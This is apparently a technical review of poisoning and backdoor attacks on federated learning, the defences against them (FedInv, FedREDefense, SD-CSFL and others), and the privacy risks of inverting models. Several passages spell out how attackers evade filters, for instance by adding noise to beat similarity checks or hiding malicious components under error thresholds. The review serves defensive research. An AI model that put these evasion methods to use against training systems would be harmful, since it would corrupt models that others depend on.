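Huang and colleagues showed that malicious clients can attack effectively with synthetic images and no real data. The attackers compute images from each new global model, label them with a false class and train on them. In one version, the model's predictions for the images are ambiguous. In the other, a generator produces images that the model does not assign to the false class. An extra term in the loss keeps the size of the update close to that of recent changes in the global model.

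The experiments used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, with ten drawn per round and a Dirichlet alpha of 0.5. Without an attack, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 50% with the small network and reduced dataset. Under the two attacks, it never rose above 25% with any of the four robust aggregation rules.

The images also helped the attackers pass the filters. Against Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to their neighbours, only 7% of malicious updates with random weights got through on CIFAR-10, compared with 88% of those made with images from the trained generator. An untrained generator reached 56%, so the global model accounted for much of the advantage. The attack was weak in the first rounds because the global model was still poor. Defenders have the same difficulty early on, and both sides get better samples as training proceeds.

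Huang and colleagues also gave the attackers real images with the same false label. The real images did less damage than the synthetic ones, so attackers who have real data may still prefer to generate images.

None of the four aggregation rules scores updates on data, so these results do not show that the attacks would pass a generator-based filter. They might well fail, because the attackers train their models to give false labels to images that the global model classifies differently, and models score higher on the server's samples when they agree with the global model. The greater concern is an attacker who trains on images like the server's samples, using the expected labels.

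To stop their own attacks, Huang and colleagues designed REFD, which tests updates on a balanced set of real, correctly labelled images. For each update $i$ it computes

$$D_i = \frac{2\,B_i V_i}{B_i + V_i}$$

Here $V_i$ is the model's average confidence in its top class, and $B_i$ is the inverse of the standard deviation, across classes, of the number of images the model assigns to each class. The server rejects the two lowest scores out of ten. On Fashion-MNIST at an alpha of 0.1, this kept accuracy above 70% under both attacks, compared with about 40% for Bulyan, the best of the existing rules.

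Those accuracies may be slightly too high, because REFD used the full test set as its reference data in the main experiments. The filter chose updates using the same images used to measure final accuracy. Using 1,000 reference images instead of 10,000 made no significant difference.

REFD's score measures how balanced and confident a model's predictions are, without comparing them with the labels. The labels serve only to make the set balanced, so the score does not directly penalize an update for correcting the global model's mistakes. But a model that shifts every label by one class, as in the label-flipping attack on the generator-based filter, gets every image wrong and still scores the same as a perfect classifier, because its predictions remain perfectly balanced and confident.

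In this formula, confidence also affects the score much less than balance does. With 1,000 images and class counts that vary by about 10, the balance $B_i$ is 0.1, and a confidence of 0.8 gives a score of 0.18. Halving the confidence lowers the score only to 0.16, while doubling the variation in the counts lowers it to 0.09.

REFD uses real reference images, so its results are not evidence that reconstructed samples work. A server could generate the same number of samples for each class and apply the same formula, but the class labels would then come from the global model. Huang and colleagues did not try this. They also found REFD less effective than other defences against Min-Max, one of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack variants, and recommend combining it with other methods.

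### Attacks that need no samples

PoisonedFL, the attack by Xie and colleagues, uses no synthetic data. It works from the global models the server sends out and needs no knowledge of the honest clients or the defence. The attackers pick a random direction at the start and push the model in that direction every round.

Xie and colleagues developed PoisonedFL after noticing that the malicious updates in earlier attacks partly cancel out across rounds. In a test of one earlier attack on MNIST, a typical malicious update reversed the sign of more than 35% of its parameters from one round to the next. PoisonedFL keeps the direction constant, so small effects add up even if a defence weakens each one. Across five datasets, it broke eight defences, including FLTrust, and in many cases reduced the global model to random guessing.

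The attackers also use the global model as feedback. If recent models have not moved in the chosen direction, the server has probably filtered out the malicious updates, and the attackers make the next ones smaller. The same feedback could help an attacker find the limits of a score-based filter without reconstructing its samples. Xie and colleagues tried a defence built to detect updates whose signs stay the same over many rounds. The attackers got around it by flipping a small random fraction of the signs each time.

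The PoisonedFL paper tests eight defences but not SafeFL, which appeared later, and the SafeFL paper tests eleven attacks but not PoisonedFL, although Minghong Fang co-wrote both. A large move in a random direction would probably raise the loss on reconstructed samples, but it is unclear whether the attack could stay below the filter's limit by taking smaller steps. If the server recomputes its samples from each new global model, those steps could accumulate as slow drift.

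## What would make the samples less dependent on a poisoned model?

A server can limit slow drift by no longer judging updates against the current model, which may itself have drifted. It can instead rely on older models, examine each client's update separately, or use evidence from outside the training process. The table orders these remedies by how much information they add to the updates the server already has.

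| Remedy | What it adds | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the samples after the early rounds | Nothing | The early rounds were nearly clean |
| Filter updates before reconstructing samples | Nothing | Honest clients form the largest group |
| Use samples from several past models | Nothing | Most of those models predate the attack |
| Invert each update and compare the results | Nothing | Fewer than half of the clients are malicious |
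| Check whether training could have produced the update | A rule about honest updates | Attackers do not simply train on poisoned data |
| Ask other clients to test the models | Clients' private examples | Most of the testers report honestly |
| Make samples independently of the federation | Knowledge from an outside source | The source is right about the task |

### Using the same updates more carefully

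Freezing the samples protects them from later attacks but preserves any earlier damage. In the one-parameter drift example, if the attack starts in the first round and the server freezes its reference at round 20, the reference is already at 0.33. The parameter then settles at 0.35 instead of 0.43, so freezing helps little.

Using several past models has a similar weakness. If the server compares updates with the average of all past models, the parameter reaches 0.17 by round 20 instead of 0.33, but it still eventually approaches 0.43 because the poisoned models come to dominate the average. Averaging gives the server more time to detect the attack but doesn't prevent it.

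Filtering updates before reconstruction helps only if the filter removes the poisoned ones. SafeFL's early clustering keeps the largest group, which attackers can form by sending nearly identical models. FPD, the method in *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, partly addresses this by rejecting any two updates whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.8, on the assumption that honest updates are never so alike. It then looks for outliers among the rest. With 50 clients, 15 of them malicious, FPD reached 73.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack that hides small coordinated changes in normal-looking updates. Training without an attack gave 75.5%. Without the similarity check, FPD's accuracy under attack fell to 68.6%.

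A server could run such a check before it stores the models for trajectory matching, but attackers who know the threshold can add independent random noise to their copies. If the noise is half as long as the shared update, the cosine between two copies falls to $1/(1 + 0.5^2) = 0.8$. Averaging 15 such copies shrinks the noise to about 13% of the shared update's length, so most of the attack survives, though the outlier check might still detect it.

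The server can also filter the samples. ABD does this by discouraging those that seem to contain triggers, but it too relies only on the poisoned model.

### FedInv: a dataset for each client

The global model combines all clients' updates, so its samples cannot show which client introduced a problem. *FedInv* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) inverts each client's update separately and compares the resulting datasets.

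In each round, the server first estimates the average gradient that client $k$ followed. It divides the client's total change by the number of training steps, which is $E n_k / B$ for $E$ passes over $n_k$ examples in batches of $B$. It then searches for dummy inputs $x'$ that would produce a matching gradient:

$$\min_{x'} \left\| \nabla_w\, \ell(x', y'; w_t) - s^t\, \frac{w_{t+1}^k - w_t}{E n_k / B} \right\|^2$$

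The labels $y'$ are random and stay fixed. The factor $s^t$ grows with the round number $t$ because updates shrink as training converges, which would otherwise make the differences between clients hard to see. Finally, the server subtracts the random starting values, which are the same for every client.

As printed, the formula has the wrong sign, since gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient, and it omits the learning rate. The comparison can still work because the same distortion applies to every client, but the dummy inputs may not resemble the client's real data.

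The server measures how far apart two dummy datasets are with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average movement needed to turn one set of values into the other. If one dataset has the values 1 and 3 and the other has 2 and 6, the pairing with the least movement takes 1 to 2 and 3 to 6, so the distance is (1 + 3)/2 = 2. FedInv computes this distance for every input feature within every class and adds up the results.

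It then scores the clients by 2-median clustering, which splits a list of numbers into two groups around two medians. The table shows Zhao and colleagues' example with four clients.

| Client | Distances to the other three | Larger group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2, 1.3, 2.5 | 1.2, 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.2, 1.5, 2.8 | 1.2, 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1.3, 1.5, 2.7 | 1.3, 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.5, 2.7, 2.8 | 2.7, 2.8 | 5.5 |

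For each client, the server adds up the distances in the larger group to get a score. It then splits the four scores in the same way, keeps clients 1 to 3 and rejects client 4. Using only the larger group stops a few attackers from inflating an honest client's score. The server also caps the number of clients it keeps, which requires an upper limit on the number of attackers.

### How well FedInv works

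The experiments used 20 clients, eight of them malicious, and ran for 20 rounds with ten local passes per round. The data were strongly non-IID because each class went to one pair of clients with a probability of 0.8. The table gives accuracy on clean images followed by attack success rate, both in per cent, for two backdoor attacks. In BadNets, the attackers train on images with triggers in every round. In model replacement, they send one scaled-up update in the last round. Loss-based rejection and FLTrust both use real, clean data.

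| Method | MNIST, BadNets | Fashion-MNIST, BadNets | MNIST, replacement | Fashion-MNIST, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 95.08 / 94.94 | 76.02 / 85.53 | 93.37 / 91.14 | 78.12 / 78.31 |
| Multi-Krum | 93.37 / 99.84 | 78.74 / 1.34 | 53.50 / 47.25 | 78.84 / 0.94 |
| Loss-based rejection | 94.06 / 93.23 | 80.13 / 88.64 | 94.39 / 0.06 | 78.23 / 0.65 |
| FLTrust | 94.25 / 87.17 | 76.05 / 55.34 | 90.68 / 1.67 | 75.87 / 3.13 |
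| FedInv | 96.02 / 0.07 | 80.88 / 0.92 | 94.97 / 0.04 | 79.02 / 0.62 |

BadNets attackers do not enlarge their updates, which makes the attack a harder test than those in FLTrust's original evaluation. On MNIST, the backdoor's success rate was 87.17% against FLTrust and 0.07% against FedInv. Real validation images did not help loss-based rejection either, because they contain no triggers. FedInv works without knowledge of the trigger, as long as the attackers' training leaves a trace in their updates that honest clients' updates lack.

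FedInv had no such advantage against untargeted attacks. Loss-based rejection was more accurate in ten of the 16 comparisons, though the two never differed by more than 1.4 percentage points. This contradicts Zhao and colleagues' statement that FedInv consistently did better than the other methods.

FedInv's threat model limits attackers to fewer than half of the clients. In one test, some attackers send obvious noise so that the others look normal by comparison. The graph of that test probably doesn't show FedInv withstanding a malicious majority, even though its horizontal axis runs to 87.5%. The values on the axis are all multiples of one eighth, so they are probably shares of the eight attackers, not of all 20 clients.

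The method also relies on numbers that clients report. *A Four-Pronged Defense* argues that clients can lie about the size of their datasets and that a server cannot know how many attackers there are. An attacker that multiplies its update by ten and claims ten times as many examples would keep the same estimated gradient and get more weight in the average. The server can reduce this risk by limiting the sizes it accepts.

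Separate inversion is also better at keeping a backdoor out than at finding one already in the global model. Once the model assigns triggered images to the attacker's class, further training on those images produces almost no gradient, so the attackers' updates look much like everyone else's. Zhao and colleagues started from a randomly initialized model, so their attackers still had to install the backdoor.

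Twenty rounds is a short test, and the growing factor $s^t$ may not suit a longer one. If $s$ were 1.1, the factor would be 6.7 after 20 rounds and about $10^{62}$ after 1,500. *A Four-Pronged Defense* criticises FedInv but does not test it, and neither do Dou and colleagues. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark suite for federated backdoor attacks, would suit an independent test because its modular design lets users add defences.

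### FedREDefense: could training have produced this update?

FedInv compares clients with each other, whereas *FedREDefense* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) checks each update separately by testing whether a small synthetic dataset can reproduce it. The idea is that training on real examples leaves a pattern in the update that a few synthetic examples can imitate, and that an update generated by a formula lacks this pattern.

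For each client, the server keeps ten synthetic examples with adjustable labels. It trains a copy of the global model on them for five steps and adjusts the examples until the resulting change resembles the client's update $g$. If the imitation is $\hat g$, the reconstruction error is

$$e = \frac{\|\hat g - g\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

If an update is (3, 4) and its imitation is (3, 2), the error is 4/25, or 0.16. Xie and colleagues observed errors of 0 to 0.3 for honest clients and 0.7 to 1.0 for attackers. Their server permanently expels any client whose error is above 0.6.

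With 28 malicious clients out of 100 and a Dirichlet alpha of 0.1, this method classified every client correctly under seven attacks on three datasets. It did the same on CIFAR-10 with 72 malicious clients. It seems to defeat a malicious majority without outside data, though it relies on a rule about what an honest update looks like, which is itself additional information. The rule doesn't test whether the training data were honest, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who trains normally on poisoned data passes.

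In experiments by Xie and colleagues, malicious clients who shifted every label by one class lowered final accuracy from 86.0% to 73.0% on Fashion-MNIST and from 61.7% to 53.0% on CIFAR-10. Attackers who also enlarged their updates as far as the test allowed lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 47.0%. Xie and colleagues consider these attacks much less damaging than the ones their method stops. Limiting the length of each update raised accuracy under the simple label attack to 83.3% on Fashion-MNIST but hardly helped on CIFAR-10.

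The threshold also lets an attacker add a malicious part to an honest update. Suppose the server can imitate the honest part perfectly, and the malicious part is at right angles to it and cannot be imitated at all. The error stays at or below 0.6 as long as the malicious part is no more than 1.22 times as long as the honest part. The server cannot imitate real honest updates perfectly, so the actual limit is lower. Lowering the threshold would reduce it further but would start to expel honest clients.

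In a comparison with SafeFL, Dou and colleagues found FedREDefense much less reliable than Xie and colleagues had reported. Under the distributed backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, its detection accuracy was 0.75 and the attack success rate was 0.49, whereas Xie and colleagues had reported perfect detection and a success rate of 0.04. In the new tests, FedREDefense missed about a quarter of the malicious clients and rejected about a quarter of the honest ones. Even with no attackers, it rejected 22% of clients.

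Differences in training probably explain part of this gap. In each round, Xie and colleagues' clients train on all their local data, while Dou and colleagues' clients take one step on a single batch. An honest client's update therefore varies more from round to round in Dou and colleagues' setup, and the ten stored examples may fit it poorly. The two papers share an author, Minghong Fang, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely explanation.

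### Tests on other clients' data

Clients hold real, labelled examples that don't come from the global model, so their data is better evidence than reconstructed samples. FLShield (Kabir et al.) uses some clients as validators to test blends of similar updates.

Validators with different data could easily disagree about the same model. FLShield therefore has them report the improvement in loss separately for each class $c$:

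$$I_c = \operatorname*{mean}_{(x,y) \in D_v,\; y = c} \big[ L(G, x, y) - L(\mathcal{E}, x, y) \big]$$

Here $G$ is the previous global model, $\mathcal{E}$ is the blend and $D_v$ is the validator's data. Suppose a blend improves the loss on cats by 0.2 and worsens it on dogs by 0.4. A validator with 90% cats would measure an overall improvement of 0.14, while one with 90% dogs would measure a worsening of 0.34. If they report by class, both validators report (0.2, −0.4). FLShield ranks blends by the result for their worst class, here −0.4, so gains on other classes cannot offset harm to one. It keeps the upper half of the ranking.

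This adds real information, but the server gets it from clients who may lie. Kabir and colleagues filter out suspicious reports, and Zheng and colleagues use a majority vote among reviewers. Both methods depend on having enough honest testers. In the machine-parts example, clients 1 to 50 would report that clients 51 to 100 have bad models, and the other half would report the reverse. The server would receive the same reports whichever half was malicious.

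If the server ranks updates individually and keeps the upper half, it also can't exclude every malicious update when most are malicious. If 60 of 100 updates are malicious, at least ten of the 50 it keeps must be malicious, even when all 40 honest updates rank first.

### Samples from an outside model

*SD-CSFL* (Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues, 2026) makes its test images with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, so neither the clients nor the global model influences them. For CIFAR-10, it uses 14,523 generated images of the ten classes in exaggerated artistic styles. The server measures how uncertain each client's model is about these images, using the entropy of its class probabilities, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. It accepts the clients whose average entropy falls between the 30th and 70th percentiles.

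The experiments also tested the method with real CIFAR-10 images in place of the generated ones. The rule was the same in both versions, so any difference in results comes from the images. The evaluations of SafeFL and the generator-based filter lack this comparison. Real images gave slightly better results, so independently generated images can come close to real validation data, at least for subjects that image generators can depict well, such as birds and lorries.

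However, the acceptance rule removes much of this independence because its percentiles come from the clients' own scores. Suppose there are 30 clients and every malicious model is more uncertain than every honest one, the pattern that Alharbi and colleagues expect from backdoors. The middle band then contains nine honest clients and three malicious ones if there are 12 attackers, but three honest and nine malicious if there are 18.

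Alharbi and colleagues nevertheless report good protection with 60% malicious clients, which is hard to reconcile with this rule. Their detection rates don't fit it either. A band from the 30th to the 70th percentile rejects 60% of all clients. If 40% are malicious and the server rejects them all, it must also reject a third of the honest ones, but the published figure is 17%. Unless this discrepancy is explained, the results are weak evidence about a malicious majority.

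The score also ignores the labels of the generated pictures, except to balance the classes. A model that gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same entropy, 0.33, as one that swaps them. In the machine-parts example, SD-CSFL could fail to distinguish the two groups even with perfect pictures of dark patches. Comparing each model's predictions with trusted labels, and accepting models by a fixed standard, would make better use of the outside information.

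### When attackers are the majority

The swap argument shows why a server needs such information once most clients are malicious. Suppose 60 of the machine-parts clients label parts with a dark patch as sound and 40 label them as faulty. The server receives the same updates whichever group is honest, so a method that accepts the updates from the 60 when they are honest will also accept them when the 60 are attackers.

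Inverting each update, storing more models or generating more samples cannot change this. FedREDefense would accept all 100 clients, because all of them actually trained. *A Four-Pronged Defense* likewise concludes that, without a "gold standard", a server using its method can only assume that the majority is reliable.

One photograph of a dark patch, labelled by a trusted engineer, can separate the two cases. If the engineer is right 90% of the time, a "faulty" label is nine times as likely when the 40 are honest as when the 60 are. Three independent "faulty" labels are $9^3$, or 729, times as likely. If the global model supplies the labels instead, they are the same in both cases, so the ratio is 1 however many samples are used. Trusted photographs of parts without dark patches would not help either, because both groups label those parts the same way.

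A defense needs a suitable test even when its data are trustworthy. In CIFAR-10 experiments with 40% malicious clients in *A Four-Pronged Defense*, FLTrust and loss-based rejection both had clean data. FLTrust reached 48.7% accuracy, while loss-based rejection ended at 10%, no better than guessing.

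## What do the samples reveal about clients?

A server that inverts its global model to get validation data is running a known privacy attack. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart inverted face-recognition models trained on photographs of 40 people. Given only a person's name and access to the model, they produced a blurred but recognisable portrait. The most skilled crowd workers could use it to pick that person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy.

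The attack worked so well partly because each class was one person. An average of ten photographs of the same person still shows what that person looks like. When a class combines many people's data, such as their handwritten threes, the average reveals little about any of them.

### Four degrees of leakage

The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that inversion can target single samples, classes or whole distributions. For validation samples, it helps to separate four degrees.

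| What a person sees in the sample | Example | What makes it likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing recognisable | A noisy pattern that the model labels "cat" | A search without an image prior |
| The average of a class | A blurred digit 3 | Many clients with similar examples |
| A recognisable member of a class | A face that resembles Alice | One person per class, a strong image prior |
| A memorised training record | One of Alice's actual photographs | Few clients, overfitting, rare or mislabelled records |

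Leakage is worse with fewer clients because each average mixes fewer contributions. If a federation has two clients with equal amounts of data, either can recover the other's update exactly by doubling the average and subtracting its own. Overfitting also increases leakage because a model that has memorised a record responds to it differently from similar records that were not in its training data.

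The average image of a class is a useful baseline for telling the second degree from the fourth. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) uses it to test how well training images can be decoded from the messages that an auditing method produces. The decoded images scored 12.4 dB on a logarithmic measure of pixel accuracy, where higher is better, and the class averages scored 12.6 dB. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, both have a typical error of about 0.24. The decoded images were therefore typical of their class, but no closer to the originals than an attacker could get from the label alone.

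### Realistic faces can be the wrong faces

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out that searching pixel by pixel gives unrealistic images. Current attacks therefore search among the outputs of an image generator trained on public data. In the experiments of *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), the generator is trained on a public collection of faces that shares no identities with the private data, so any resemblance between a result and its target must come from the attacked model. One attack in these experiments adjusts the generator's input for 50 steps for each of 100 targets.

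But such a generator makes nearly every result look like a real person, even when it doesn't resemble the target. Researchers usually count successes with a second classifier, but *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) shows faces that this standard test accepts with high confidence although they lack the target person's features. These errors could arise because an image tuned to satisfy one classifier may also satisfy another trained on the same data. Published success rates may therefore overstate how many people an attacker could recognise.

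A failed attack doesn't necessarily mean that the data is safe. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) reports that one attack failed because it could not get gradients through palmprint classifiers that use 8-bit numbers. An attacker who found another way to estimate the gradients might still succeed.

### When a client runs the attack

Clients can also invert the global model, as Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz showed in *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017). A malicious client trained a generator to imitate a class that only other clients held, using the shared model as the discriminator. The client then gave the fake images a different label and trained on them. The victim's next updates had to add more information about the real images to the shared model to keep the two classes apart.

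The server in Zafar and colleagues' defence trains its generator in much the same way but leaves out the step that provokes the victim, so it should learn less about clients. The similarity is still hard to reconcile with their statement that the samples work "without exposing any client data".

*Robust Federated Learning Mitigates Client-side Training Data Distribution Inference Attacks* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) repeated the attack with ten clients, one of them malicious. Five clients held each label. The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between the attacker's images and real ones, where 1 means identical. InferGuard, the defence the paper proposes, discards updates far from the median.

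| Dataset | Plain averaging | Differential privacy | InferGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| AT&T faces | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| House numbers | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Traffic signs | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

InferGuard helps because this attacker has to send unusual updates. It would not stop a server or an honestly training client from inverting the model. The scores lack a baseline, such as the similarity between two real images of the same digit, so they don't show whether the attacker learned more than the general look of the class.

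### What the defences claim

Zhao and colleagues call the inversion in FedInv "privacy-respecting". They compared a client's original images with the dummy images that the server computed in 700 steps, with a mini-batch size of ten, and could see nothing private in the dummy images. This is plausible, because FedInv matches an average over many training steps and gives the dummy images random labels, both of which should blur the result. But the server chooses how to label the dummy images, so a curious server could search for the labels too, as the attack that FedInv adapts does, using the same client update.

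*DYNAFED* gives four reasons why its samples raise no privacy concerns:

- The server uses only global models that it already has.
- It keeps the samples to itself.
- The global models mix information from all the clients.
- The samples do not look real, and earlier work had discussed the privacy of similar methods.

The first two reasons concern limits on who gains access, not what the samples contain. The third is stronger when many clients contribute, as they did in the DynaFed experiments. The fourth relies on how the samples look and on a paper that later drew serious criticism.

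Zafar and colleagues argue mainly that the generator never sees client data, but clients trained the global model on that data. Their evaluation measures accuracy and attacker detection, not leakage.

### Why appearance is weak evidence

A synthetic sample can reveal a training record even if it resembles none of them. In the earlier regression example, the synthetic pair (1.41, 3.54) looks like none of the records (1, 3), (1, 4) and (2, 4), but it reveals that $x^2$ averages 2 and $xy$ averages 5. Suppose an attacker knows that there are three records and has the first two. The totals are 6 and 15, so the third record has $x^2 = 6 - 1 - 1 = 4$ and $xy = 15 - 3 - 4 = 8$. If inputs are positive, the third record must be (2, 4).

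Zhao and Zhang (2025) show something similar for image networks in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* They used a membership inference attack, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. They mislabelled 500 CIFAR-10 images, because a network can learn a wrong label only by memorising it. For each training method they built 32 models, and each mislabelled image was in the private data for half of them.

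For data-free distillation, the attack detected 43.38% of the members from the student alone, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, so it would wrongly flag ten out of 10,000 non-members. One generated image did not look like a private image (their SSIM was only 0.1661), but it activated the teacher's memory of that image, and the teacher's outputs for the two had a correlation of nearly 0.999.

*Leaky Students* (2026) reports a related effect in language models. Student models leaked which examples were in the training data even though their training input left out the protected answers.

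These results do not carry over directly to a validation set. A student trains on many generated images and copies the teacher's outputs on them, whereas a server may keep only 100 samples. Mislabelled images are also a deliberately hard case. Still, the experiments show that samples are not necessarily private just because they look different.

### Samples made from the training history

Trajectory matching did much better in the same tests. The table shows, as percentages, accuracy on clean images and the share of members the attack detected at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. DP-SGD, the standard method for training with differential privacy, limits each record's influence and adds noise.

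| Training method | Accuracy | Members detected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on private data | 94.78 | 100.00 |
| Data-free distillation | 92.09 | 43.38 |
| Trajectory matching, starting from private images | 81.81 | 1.51 |
| Trajectory matching, starting from other images | 80.42 | 0.18 |
| DP-SGD, tuned for high accuracy | 90.36 | 9.31 |
| DP-SGD, tuned for medium accuracy | 83.26 | 0.40 |

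A detection rate of 0.18% is close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. Zhao and Zhang point out that trajectory matching uses the early and middle parts of training, before the network has memorised the mislabelled images. This is reassuring for SafeFL and DynaFed, which use only the first rounds. DynaFed also starts its samples from random noise. But these experiments distilled 10,000 images from one large, balanced dataset, so they are weak evidence about a federation with few clients or one person per class.

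In the version that starts from private images, the membership attack detected few members, even though the finished images looked almost the same as the private ones. A membership test can therefore miss visible leakage, so researchers need to test reconstruction separately.

On privacy, *DYNAFED* cites *Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022), which argues that dataset condensation, also called dataset distillation, protects the original data. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022) dispute this in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*. Dong and colleagues compared condensation with keeping a random 1% of the data, and reported an attack advantage over guessing of 92.8% for the random subset. Carlini and colleagues found that the correct figure was 1.6%. The figure for condensation was 1.06%, give or take 1.20 points, so condensation had no demonstrable benefit over the random subset.

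Carlini and colleagues then tested a worst case. They kept only one or two examples of one CIFAR-10 class, condensed the data from a random start and trained classifiers on the result. An attacker could tell with 100% accuracy whether the second example had been included. The condensation method matched average features instead of a training path, but the danger is relevant to any federation in which one or two people make up a class.

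*Turning Black Box into White Box* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports much more leakage from trajectory matching. With a ResNet-18 and 100 synthetic images per class, its membership attack detected 3.2% of members for one method and 76.0% for another, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

Their choice of data makes these figures hard to interpret. They distilled 80% of the training set and used the other 20% as the "members" in the attacker's own dataset, even though those images played no part in the distillation. For CIFAR-10, the rest of the attacker's data came from CINIC-10, a related collection, so an attack could score well by recognising which collection an image came from. For reconstruction, Chen and colleagues count an image as a recovered member if a classifier assigns it to the right class, but this kind of test accepts the wrong faces.

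### Stronger tests

In a convincing test, an attacker would see only the reconstructed samples and try to decide whether a chosen record was used in training. A researcher could simulate the same federation many times, leave the record out of half the runs, and reconstruct samples from each run. A second version would leave out a whole client, since one client may contribute thousands of related records. Running the same attacks on the global model would show how much of the model's leakage carries over to the samples.

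The chosen records should include the hardest to hide, such as members of rare classes. The detection rate at a very low false alarm rate is more informative than average accuracy, because an attack that is useless on most people may still identify a few with certainty. Measuring this detection rate takes many trials, since a false alarm rate of 0.1% allows only one false alarm in a thousand non-member trials. Zhao and Zhang had 8,000 non-member trials per method.

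To test for reconstruction, the researcher can compare each sample's distance to the nearest training image with its distance to the nearest unseen image of the same class. The two sets of real images should be the same size, since a larger set is more likely to contain a close match by chance. If samples are consistently closer to the training images, they contain information about those images beyond the general look of the class.

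### Do useful samples have to be faithful?

Validation data that is better for scoring updates does not always reveal more about the clients. The regression pair ranks models as well as the real records do but reveals only two averages, and an average over many clients need not expose any one of them.

The trade-off returns when the information needed for a score comes from very few people. Suppose only one hospital in a federation treats a certain disease. The server can detect an update that ruins the diagnosis of this disease only if its samples contain something about how the disease looks, and the global model learned all of that from the one hospital's patients. The server could leave the disease out of its samples, but then an attacker could damage the diagnosis unnoticed.

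The model also affects how recognisable the samples are. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes privacy against inversion to "adversarially non-robust features", patterns that very small changes to an image can disrupt. A global model trained to ignore such patterns might resist some attacks better but give more recognisable samples when inverted.

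### Storing and sharing the samples

Reconstruction gives the server no new information about clients, and the individual updates it already holds usually reveal more than the samples do. But the server now runs an inversion that it previously only could have run, and this creates files that someone can copy, steal or keep for too long.

SafeFL's samples stay in use throughout training. If a client leaves and asks the server to delete its data, deleting the client's updates would not remove their influence from the samples. FedInv's dummy datasets are more sensitive because each corresponds to a known client, but the server needs them only to compare the updates of one round and could delete them right after.

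Sharing the samples matters most when the recipient did not already have the models. Clients that have taken part from the start would learn little from the samples. A client that joins in round 500 has never seen the first 25 global models, and samples made from those models would give it some information about them. Outsiders who can only query the finished model would gain more. Chen and colleagues describe how someone with a published synthetic set can train a local copy of the model and then use attacks that need access to its internals.

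### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of a computation. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The differential privacy guarantee also covers anything computed later from the result without going back to the data. If the whole sequence of global models is differentially private, samples made from it are too, whatever they look like.

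Differential privacy also limits membership attacks, because the detection rate can be at most $e^\varepsilon$ times the false alarm rate, plus $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 2$, a negligible $\delta$ and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, an attacker can detect at most 0.74% of members. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the bound is 298%, so it sets no limit, although actual attacks may detect far fewer members than the formula allows.

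The unit of protection matters as much as $\varepsilon$. If the guarantee covers single photographs at $\varepsilon$ and Alice has ten, the guarantee for Alice as a person is only $10\varepsilon$. Hitaj and colleagues stressed that record-level privacy is not designed to stop their attack, which reconstructs a class instead of a record. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues found that differential privacy hardly changed the attacker's images. A federation can protect whole clients instead, but this still does not hide what many clients have in common.

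Protecting whole clients harms the model much less when many clients take part in each round. The server shortens any update longer than $C$ to length $C$, adds random noise to the sum and divides by the number of clients. Suppose the model has 270,000 parameters and the noise on each has a standard deviation of $C$. The length of the noise vector is then about $\sqrt{270{,}000}\,C$, or $520C$. Dividing by the number of clients reduces this to $52C$ with ten clients per round and $0.05C$ with 10,000.

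Some of the noise cancels out over many rounds, but a server that builds samples from a short early history has only a few. With ten clients, trajectory matching would mostly reproduce noise. A generator would work from a less accurate model, since even in Zhao and Zhang's central training, the more private version of DP-SGD lost more than 11 points of accuracy. None of the defences has published results under differential privacy, so the effect on update scoring is unknown.

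Noise that the server adds also does not protect clients from the server, which has already seen their updates. Clients could add the noise before sending their updates, but in this example the noise would be 520 times the length of each update, and the scores would be meaningless.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server without making the global model less accurate. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number for every parameter. One client adds it and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel in the sum. If two clients have the values 3 and 5 and agree on 40, they send 43 and −35. The server can add these to get 8 but learns nothing else about either value.

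The protocol stops the server from scoring individual clients, which is what the samples were intended for. The server can still invert the global model, so the privacy risk of the samples remains. The protocol also rules out FedInv.

One compromise is to divide the clients into small groups, apply secure aggregation within each and score the group averages. But a single attacker can spoil a whole group. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server forms random groups of five, only about 16% of the groups, or three out of 20, contain no attacker. Smaller groups would save more honest updates but hide each client less. A cryptographic protocol could instead compute the scores on hidden updates and reveal only the decisions, but this would take much more computation.

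### When the law treats a model as anonymous

European data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so whether it applies to a trained model depends on whether the model counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 (December 2024) that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. It asked authorities to decide case by case.

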